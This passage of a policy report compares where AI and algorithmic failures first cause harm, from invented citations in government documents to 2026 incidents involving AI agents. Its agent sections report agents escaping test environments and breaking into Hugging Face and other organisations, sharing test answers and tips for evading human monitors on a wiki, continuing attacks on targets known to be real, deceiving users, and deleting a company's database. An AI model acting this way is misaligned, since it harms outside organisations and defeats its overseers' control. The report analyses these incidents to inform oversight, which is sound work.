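All of these explanations may be partly right. Every MAX had the design fault, and local maintenance and training affected which aircraft crashed first. Better maintenance might have saved the Lion Air flight, but it would have left the same fault in hundreds of other aircraft.

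After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, with a reminder to pilots, while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, regulators that had relied on the FAA's judgement grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. China and Indonesia grounded it on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

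### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Indonesia was also among the first to act in January 2026, when users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were using its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so on 11 January (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*). Users misused Grok deliberately, and the images harmed people in many countries, so the episode is little evidence of where failures begin, though it is more useful for judging how quickly governments can respond.

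Malaysia first sent notices to X and xAI, which develops Grok, demanding stronger safeguards. In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images, which leaves victims to do the checking after the harm is done. Malaysia's regulator then cut off access to Grok until effective safeguards were in place.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general on 14 January, and the European Commission on 26 January. None of the three blocked Grok when announcing its investigation. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Several governments were pressing X by then, so the change cannot be attributed to the two blocks alone.

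Unlike a block, an investigation can obtain internal documents and force changes that also protect users in other countries. But investigations are slow. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its case nine months after opening it.

### Can a ban replace technical capacity?

The Grok case suggests that a government with little bargaining power over a foreign supplier can still block its product. The government doesn't need access to the model, because anybody can see the harmful images and check whether the safeguards work by running a few trials with an ordinary account. Indonesian officials reported initial findings that the safeguards were ineffective. Blocking a chatbot also causes little inconvenience when people have alternatives. Some users will get round the block with software that hides their location, but the block still reduces casual use.

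Lifting a ban safely takes more skill than imposing one. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after X had promised improvements. To check whether such a promise holds, a regulator must test the system repeatedly, in local languages, and after each update. Aviation regulators faced the same problem on a larger scale with the 737 MAX. Countries grounded it within days, but the FAA took 20 months to approve its return. European regulators did their own checks before following in January 2021, and Indonesia waited until December 2021.

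Bans are least useful against the failures that are hardest to detect. Kenyans had little evidence for banning the health insurance formula until journalists rebuilt it, and if it were banned, the government would still need another way to set premiums. A block at the border would not affect an open-weight model that a ministry had already downloaded.

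## Where have chatbots and AI agents caused harm so far?

Several governments have published documents citing studies that don't exist, even though invented references are among the easiest AI failures to catch, because anyone can look them up. A chatbot asked for evidence can make up a plausible author, title and journal, and a hurried official may copy them into a report.

### Invented sources in official documents

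In April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment. The news site News24 found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references did not exist; evidently nobody had looked them up. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft about two weeks after publication. He later said that he had given his department "very, very robust" feedback since the first draft, as Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*.

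An AI failure has delayed South Africa's plan for governing AI by nearly a year. Malatsi has promised a new draft by March 2027. In the meantime, the World Bank has left the country off its list of economies with an AI strategy, according to McLeod (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report*.

Australia's government was similarly embarrassed in 2025. It had paid the consultancy Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the software that automatically penalises jobseekers for breaking benefit rules. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published review cited works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from the court case that ended Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded part of its fee.

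The news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited seven studies that did not exist. Some references contained traces of a chatbot's output, but the White House did not confirm that anyone had used AI. It blamed the errors on formatting and replaced the report.

| Document | Who noticed | Time until the press reported it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US report on children's health, May 2025 | Journalists | One week | Corrected report |
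| Australian review of welfare software, July 2025 | An academic | Under two months | Corrected report and partial refund |
| South African draft AI policy, April 2026 | Journalists | About two weeks | Withdrawal, with a new draft due by March 2027 |

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) counts five cases of AI-generated material in official or quasi-official documents by June 2026. South Africa's press was about as quick as the press in the two richer countries, and its government took the most drastic action. But the documents in all three countries were prominent and public, and had many critical readers. If an official used a chatbot to assess a disability claim and the chatbot invented a medical source, probably only the claimant would have a reason to check.

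Chatbots may also have contributed to deaths. In 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. American parents have since sued Character.AI and OpenAI over their children's deaths. The extent of the chatbots' responsibility is still disputed. The best-known early cases come from rich countries, where a larger share of people use chatbots. That fits the expectation that harm will appear first where use is heaviest, but it is weak evidence because families in those countries can also sue more easily.

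### The agent incidents of 2026

The table lists the main incidents of 2026 in which AI agents did more than anyone had intended. Many of the dates come from Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, published by the Associated Press.

| When it happened | What the agents affected | Who traced it to them | When the link became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The database of PocketOS, a software company | PocketOS | April |
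| May | Three companies, during a Google test | Google confirmed it after a newspaper's inquiry | 18 September |
| May | RubyGems, a public library of code | Outside researchers | September |
| May to July | A German wiki and other small websites | Outside researchers | 4 September |
| 28 May and 9 June | Canada's national archive (attempts failed) | An outside research lab | 28 September |
| 18 June | An Australian health statistics portal | OpenAI | 24 September |
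| June and July | Hugging Face, an AI company | Hugging Face suspected an AI agent, and OpenAI identified its own | 21 July |
| By July | Three organisations, during Anthropic tests | Anthropic | 30 July |
| 18 July | A police website in Philadelphia | Anthropic | 9 October |
| 25–28 July | Outside organisations, during a British government test (attempts failed) | The government testers | Early August |
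| By August | One company, during a Meta test | Meta disclosed it | 5 August |
| Not disclosed | Several Indian organisations | AI companies | 15 October |

PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's working database and all its backups in nine seconds after misinterpreting a routine task, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours, and customers lost reservations and records.

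Several individuals and small organisations have had similar accidents. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists reports of agents deleting a course provider's database and 15 years of one family's photographs. Victims notice this kind of failure quickly, but by then the data may be gone.

People at RubyGems saw the damage immediately but did not know the cause. On 12 May, its security team reported a major attack involving hundreds of code packages and stopped accepting new accounts. Four months later, three outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). Willison points out that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own records or found it and not told RubyGems. OpenAI said it was investigating (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents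 to RubyGems Attack*).

The German wiki was for software developers and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They used it to exchange answers to a timed test, as well as tips for cheating and avoiding human monitors. Willison reports that a moderator noticed the first posts on 2 June and removed them, but two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week.

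Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after people linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. OpenAI therefore probably knew about the activity by July, but acknowledged it only after outside researchers published their findings in September.

### Accidents, misalignment and weak containment

The most severe known break-in started with an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also compromised at least three other outside systems, according to *Rogue AI agent hit at least four targets* (Gibson, 2026).

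OpenAI had missed at least two warnings. About a month before the test, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). Hugging Face then detected the breach itself, and OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July.

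OpenAI had far more money, skill and access than the Kenyan health authority but made a similar mistake. At both, someone saw a problem in time, but the system kept running. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, reviewed the Hugging Face incident without payment but could not determine why OpenAI missed the warnings. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own investigation process.

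Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors gave Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way out. Anthropic had told its models to break into a fictional target, but they attacked real organisations instead. The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the break-ins by those companies' models at seven organisations are not evidence of seven independent failures.

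Weak containment explains how these models reached real organisations, but not everything they did there. According to the AI Incident Database, one Claude model reportedly kept attacking in four runs after recognising that its target was probably real. Another stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The first model's behaviour looks misaligned, because developers don't want a test to continue against a real company. The comparison is imperfect because the two models faced different targets.

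Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also lost control of some agents. It found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the internet in 122 attempts at two security challenges (Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*). The attacks failed, and the institute knew of no harm. Most of the behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American.

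The clearest evidence of misalignment comes from tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government websites without authorisation while doing research for OpenAI, such as finding out how much governments spend per person on medicines for skin conditions. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report of at least four incidents at government and university sites, in which nobody had told the agents to break in.

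Some critics blame these incidents on careless companies. OpenAI has partly conceded this, saying that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Others object to describing agents as if they were people. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, criticised METR for calling agents "misleading" or "colluding".

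That is a fair warning against reading human motives into software, but it doesn't explain why an agent looking for public statistics would try to get past a website's security. Better restrictions might have stopped the agent from reaching the site, but its developer still would not have intended the attempt.

### Australia, Canada and India

The Australian agencies seem not to have noticed the agents. OpenAI found the activity during a review in mid-August and told four government bodies between 10 and 24 September, according to Zahn in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The first known access to the health statistics portal was on 18 June, about three months before OpenAI told the government. The portal held only totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and OpenAI said its agents had not accessed any individual medical or crime records.

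In October 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, disclosed that AI agents under test had read business records in live Indian systems, including personal data and confidential material. The victims had not noticed. According to the advisory, published in CERT-In's *Advisories*, the AI companies reported every case after reviewing their own records. *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls the advisory India's first official account of this kind.

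Australia has stronger institutions than India. They did not help it detect the agents, but they may have helped afterwards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive and publicly complained about the delay. OpenAI apologised, named the four bodies, and promised a taskforce and credits for its services. The Indian agency's advisory named neither the AI companies nor the victims. The agency may have been protecting the victims, but people whose data the agents read cannot tell from the advisory whether they were affected.

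The outside lab Transluce found signs that AI agents had tried to hack Library and Archives Canada, and reported its findings four months after the first attempt. The government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although the agents' behaviour resembled that of OpenAI's agents at the time.

The Philadelphia incident involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a form saying it might have information. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective wasted time on it. A police force without a spam filter could have spent days on a false lead or questioned an innocent person.

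No African government seems to have published an account like India's. The AI Incident Database includes attacks that used AI agents against Thailand's finance ministry, Taiwanese government systems and health organisations in Argentina, but these were deliberate, so they fall outside the comparison between weak oversight and heavy use.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against their users' intentions. It had 44 entries by late 2026:

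| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of AI models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| AI companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR graded each of the 44 cases for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of the cases "if applied".

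That condition matters a great deal outside AI companies, because a ministry that never checks its agents' records would miss even the clumsiest deception. Most of the catalogue's cases also come from models that newer ones have since replaced, and monitoring may become less reliable as agents improve.

METR's catalogue is a poor guide to where agents misbehave most. Anthropic's reports supplied seven times as many cases as OpenAI's blog post, and 13 of the 21 came from the report on a single model. Yet OpenAI's agents account for more of the known incidents involving outsiders in mid-2026. Much of the difference in case counts probably reflects how much each company publishes. METR also cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

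None of the sources would include an incident at a Ghanaian ministry or a Brazilian hospital, even if one had happened. The catalogue is evidence that agents sometimes deceive people, but not that they do so mainly at leading AI companies.

### Does misaligned AI do harm first near the frontier?

Nearly all the known break-ins by misaligned or badly contained agents began at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. One explanation is that only these companies had agents capable of breaking in. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, so no customer could have had the same accident with it.

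The other explanation is that AI companies keep better records. An organisation that keeps no logs would find no evidence that its agents had misbehaved, even if they had. Searching logs is also expensive. Zahn reports that OpenAI is spending more than half a million dollars a day to search about 50 petabytes of them. Rwanda had raised $1.2 million for its entire AI policy by the end of 2023, which would pay for about two days of that search.

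Even the leading companies' records became public slowly. Volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry course, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The researcher Andrew Yoon told Reuters there was almost certainly more to find (The Express Tribune, 2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations, though a notification does not mean its agents accessed private information or compromised a system.

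OpenAI was also still learning what its agents had done. In late September, it disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but it would not say whether the images showed real people (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). The company told ITPro that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

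Differences in capability probably explain most of the concentration of sophisticated break-ins. Few other organisations were running such powerful agents without safeguards in mid-2026, and victims as capable as Hugging Face might have noticed if agents from elsewhere had attacked them. Differences in record-keeping could explain much more of the pattern in small failures, because almost anyone can use a model like Haiku 4.5, and a false form submitted by a small firm's agent would be unlikely to reach the news.

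The agents came from frontier AI developers, but the harm often happened elsewhere. A test in California could affect a person in India or Australia who didn't use AI at all. Hardly anyone was watching some of the targets, such as the dormant German wiki, but that wasn't true of others, such as the technology company Hugging Face. OpenAI says its agents reached government and university sites partly because research agents look for authoritative sources.

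None of these agent incidents has clearly been serious. They are not known to have caused any deaths, large financial losses or mass denial of services. Misaligned AI has done less documented damage than the simple formulas used in Australia and Kenya. The agent cases support the expectation that misaligned AI will first cause harm near the frontier, but they provide little evidence about where that harm will first become severe.

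### When agents spread to small firms and government offices

The pattern could change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose leading developers run 900,000 of every million agent tasks and catch 95% of failures, while everyone else runs 100,000 and catches 20%. The developers' agents fail in 0.5% of tasks, because some are unfinished models without safeguards, and everyone else's fail in 0.1%.

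| Share of tasks run outside leading developers | Uncaught failures at developers | Uncaught failures elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | 80 |
| 30% | 175 | 240 |

Most uncaught failures would start to happen outside the leading developers, even though those developers would still run 70% of the tasks. This shift would come later if the products small firms buy included good monitoring, and sooner if agents with access to old, poorly secured systems failed more often.

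The AI Incident Database lists a report of an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while booking for its user. At a public hospital, the same behaviour could cause a patient to miss an operation, and the patient would have little reason to suspect an agent. In Toronto, a Meta agent reportedly gave out a seller's home address and arranged a pickup the seller did not expect.

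Accidents like the one at PocketOS could also be worse in a government office. A company can ask its customers to resend their bookings, but a land registry or benefits office might hold the only proof of what people own or are owed. Keeping a separate backup that no agent can access would prevent much of that damage and requires no AI expertise.

Break-ins would be harder to deal with. The Indian organisations learned about theirs only because AI companies had kept records and searched them. If a small firm ran an agent on an open-weight model and kept no logs, the firm and its victim might never find out.

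## Can outside oversight make up for weak local oversight?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Indian organisations and read their business records. The organisations did not notice, and found out because AI companies searched their own logs. So outsiders can catch some failures that everybody in the affected country has missed.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 1,600 failures a year got through in the place with weak oversight and 1,000 in the place with strong oversight. If outsiders caught 600 of the 1,600, or about 38%, the first uncaught failure would be equally likely to happen in either place. They would have to catch more if they also helped the place with strong oversight.

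### What developers can see

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can look for problems in every country where people use it. Segun and colleagues report that OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election. That was deliberate misuse, but the same access lets a company look for unreliable or misaligned behaviour by the model. Developers can also produce estimates that few health ministries could. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

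The developer sees the conversation but usually not what happens next. Suppose a benefits office asks a hosted model whether a family qualifies for help, and the model misreads a payslip. The developer's logs may contain the payslip and the wrong answer, but the request looks routine, and the developer never learns that the office turned the family away. Monitoring by developers is therefore better suited to catching misaligned agents than ordinary mistakes.

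Developers can act quickly once they find a problem, by closing an account or changing the model for everybody. But a small country can't easily make them look for problems there. Facebook, for example, had access to every post on its platform in Myanmar but employed very few people who could read them.

### Open-weight models

Developers can't monitor an open-weight model that someone else runs privately. African companies are adopting such models, mainly because they are cheap. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) describes JibuDocs, a Kenyan tool that makes paper legal records searchable. Its founder, Sentai Simons, spent about $25,000 developing and maintaining it with a Chinese model, and says a commercial service such as Claude would have cost over $1 million. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims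 and looks for fraud, uses both Chinese and Western models.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, has a reason to promote Chinese technology, but a Radio France Internationale report, allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), describes the same trend. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of worldwide downloads from its model-sharing site over the past year. Download counts don't measure how many decisions people make with each copy.

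There is much less evidence about governments. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (Zhang, 2026) reports that some projects in Kenya plan to use DeepSeek's technology against phone fraud. *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* (Njaaga) reports that Kenyan researchers want African governments to build their own systems on Chinese open models. Nobody seems to have counted how many ministries already build on these models.

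Many organisations use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could monitor that use. A local auditor can test a private copy without a foreign company's permission. The copy also stays the same until its owner changes it, so test results stay valid for longer. The money Simons saved would pay for a lot of testing, but organisations that save money this way may not spend any of it on checks.

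### Can funders require independent checks?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that development banks and donors could improve oversight faster than regulators. They want every grant or loan for an AI system to require and fund an independent evaluation, and to commit everyone, before the results are known, to publishing them. Even the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets conditions for its projects, does not mention AI.

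The best precedent they cite comes from medicine. In 2005, medical journal editors began requiring trials to be registered as a condition of publication, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. The fall suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to emphasise, though other changes in medicine may explain part of it.

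Journals have power over nearly every medical researcher because they control publication, but a funder has power only over the systems it pays for. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate dedicated funding for AI in international development at $350 million to $600 million a year. Brazil's national AI plan alone averages about $850 million a year. Conditions on aid would therefore have more effect in countries that depend heavily on donors than in Brazil or India, which can pay for their own systems.

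Eticas has shown that basic checks are feasible in poorer countries. Between 2022 and 2026, it worked with Germany's development agency to assess 13 systems in Africa and Asia. The systems included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a tool for spotting cashew disease in Ghana and a chatbot that summarises public audit reports in Uganda. The teams behind them shared their documents, code and data, and answered questions from Eticas and local experts.

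The assessments found something to improve in every system. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, Eticas recommended using more balanced data on men and women and removing farmers' identities before publishing any records. For the Rwandan system, it recommended adding population and construction data so that the risk maps would show where people live now. A farming adviser used in Kenya and India had good checks on its answers, but no plan for handling AI incidents and no organised defence against users who try to manipulate it with hidden instructions.

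Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't say which of these recommendations the teams adopted. They concede that a team would get no certificate, contract or extra funding for following all of them. Most of the systems were at an early stage, and their developers were willing to share information. But an agency that already relies on a model to refuse benefits has much more to lose from an audit.

Funders may also have promoted the system that needs checking. World Bank economists helped develop the proxy means test, the method that now overcharges poor households in Kenya. The institution that funded the Latin American child-welfare model commissioned an audit, but the report was never released. Eticas also audited a Latin American government's system for matching jobseekers to vacancies, and that report is unpublished too. Of its three full audits in the region, only the one of Robot Laura has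 been published.

A contract that guarantees publication would help with this, although a funder could still choose a friendly auditor or ask narrow questions. Some funders acknowledge they have neglected oversight. In the foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar complains that funders would rather pay for training and conferences than for disclosure, remedies and independent oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard list Dhar's own foundation among those that don't require independent evaluation as a condition of their grants.

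### Do European and American laws protect people elsewhere?

The EU's AI Act mainly protects people in the EU. It covers foreign companies that sell AI systems there, but it generally doesn't cover a European company's system that is sold and used only in Kenya. People elsewhere can still benefit, because developers often offer the same model in many countries. If a developer fixes a dangerous fault to satisfy European or Californian officials, users in Nairobi will usually get the fix as well.

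The incident-reporting rules are less help, partly because they work best for sudden disasters. Gomez and colleagues compared them with the EU's rules for reporting technical failures at financial firms, known as DORA:

| | What triggers a report | Are related small harms added together? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In most cases, serious harm that has already happened | No working method |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly harm above a high threshold, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
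| DORA | Measures such as clients affected (over 10%, or 100,000) and duration (over 24 hours) | Yes, if they share a cause |

A rule that treats each incident separately could miss harm like Robodebt's, because the average false debt was only about 4,070 Australian dollars. Under a rule like DORA's, officials would have added the debts together, and the number of people affected would have passed 100,000 early in 2017. California's law wouldn't have covered Robodebt in any case, because it applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

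Developers also have some discretion over what to report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets them judge whether a near miss is important enough to report, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A report filed in Brussels or Sacramento does not automatically reach the country where the harm happened. There seems to be no documented case yet of either law stopping an AI failure in a developing country.

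### An African institute and cross-border alerts

In 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI safety institute that would test models developed in Africa and study the most capable foreign ones. It could fill part of the gap left by richer countries' institutes. They also want an early-warning system covering more than 25 African languages, but it would look for deepfakes and disinformation, not wrongful decisions by a welfare office.

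Africa has several new AI bodies but apparently no continent-wide AI safety institute. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched a research hub on AI safety in September 2025, according to *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025). AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) lists Canadian and British public bodies as supporters of the network behind the hub. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026, according to *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026).

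The African Union has moved more slowly. In April 2026, the Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) directed the Union's staff to "explore" setting up a centre of excellence on AI. It asked for regular reports on emerging risks, but did not mention a safety institute or a system for sharing incident alerts.

Lack of computing power is an obstacle to some of this work. Segun and colleagues report that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard to run large automated tests on the most capable models. But an ordinary laptop is enough to test a formula like Kenya's, and to examine systems of that kind an institute would mainly need access to data and the power to demand answers.

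Few countries are ready to warn each other about AI failures. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that about two thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting signs of risk, but fewer than 30% had them for cross-border warnings and joint exercises.

Gomez and colleagues designed a test for deciding which incidents need an international response. When they applied it to ten cases, five qualified for international coordination, two for an alert and three for neither. This was a desk exercise, so it can't show whether governments would act in time. The test gives priority to severe harm that spreads across borders. Kenya's overcharging affects only Kenyans, so it would probably lead to an alert at most, perhaps for other countries that use similar formulas.

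Cross-border alerts would be more useful for AI agents. OpenAI took weeks to warn Australian government bodies about intrusions. A duty to notify victims within days would have shortened that delay, and it would help countries that can't detect such intrusions themselves. India's government guidelines propose a national incident database where reporting would not risk a penalty. That could encourage companies to disclose failures, but only those that somebody has noticed.

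### What journalists, courts and campaigners need

Journalists could rebuild Kenya's health insurance formula because the Ombudsman had enforced their request for information. The Colombian group Fundación Karisma studied Sisbén IV, an algorithm that classifies households for social programmes, without access to the system's data or code. It could therefore analyse the official documents but not measure how many households the algorithm misclassified.

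A government can therefore get its systems checked cheaply by giving people a right to information, provided that somebody enforces that right. Investigators also need money and statistical skill, so few local newspapers could repeat an investigation like Kenya's for every algorithm.

Publicity alone may not stop a harmful system, and Kenya's formula is still in use six months after the investigation. Courts have more power. In the Buenos Aires facial recognition case, the court could demand the kind of evidence that Amnesty failed to get in Telangana and could rule against the system. But a court can act only if somebody brings a case and the system has broken a law.

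### Cheap local safeguards

Governments can run a small trial before a national launch without a new AI regulator. The journalists found that Kenya's formula overestimated spending for 80% of the poorest households. If Kenya had checked the formula against the real spending of 100 such households, it would almost certainly have seen the problem, because in a sample of that size, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about eight points.

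Small trials are much worse at finding rare harms. An agency would need to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of an error that affects one person in 1,000. Trials also prevent harm only if somebody acts on the results. Australia piloted Robodebt, and consultants tested Kenya's formula before launch, but both governments went ahead.

A right to human review can protect people from errors that a trial misses. The strongest evidence comes from Australia, where nothing went wrong on Robodebt's scale while officials still checked each file. They could get information from the person or the employer that the computer didn't have. But reviewers who see only the model's output are less likely to spot its mistakes, and the Dutch scandal shows that people can apply a harsh rule as thoroughly as a machine.

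Checking everything by hand is often impractical. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments, and checking them by hand at the earlier rate of 20,000 a year would have taken more than 43 years. An agency could instead require a person to approve each refusal or debt, and check a random sample of the other decisions. Without the sample, it would learn about errors in those decisions only from people who complain. Kenya's door-to-door registration drive in November 2026 was a chance to run such a check cheaply, by asking a random sample of households about their actual income and spending.

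Public registers of algorithms let journalists and citizens know that a system exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki publish registers, and GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, maintains one for state algorithms. There is little evidence that registers alone reduce harm. Kenya published its general formula before launch, but without the variables, so outsiders couldn't check it. A useful entry would list the information a system uses, its error rates for different groups and how to appeal.

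Better evidence supports the power to suspend a system. Suspending Robodebt in January 2017, when newspapers were already reporting the problem, could have spared more than 300,000 people. Arizona had no approval process for self-driving cars, but it stopped Uber's tests eight days after a fatal crash.

Someone outside the agency should be able to order a suspension, because the agency may benefit from the errors, as Michigan's did from its fines. The government also needs a fallback during a suspension. Kenya could charge informal households the minimum of 300 shillings while it corrected its formula, though it would lose money from those who can afford more. If a foreign company supplies the system, the contract can give the government the right to test and suspend it. The government will find this easiest to negotiate before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale.
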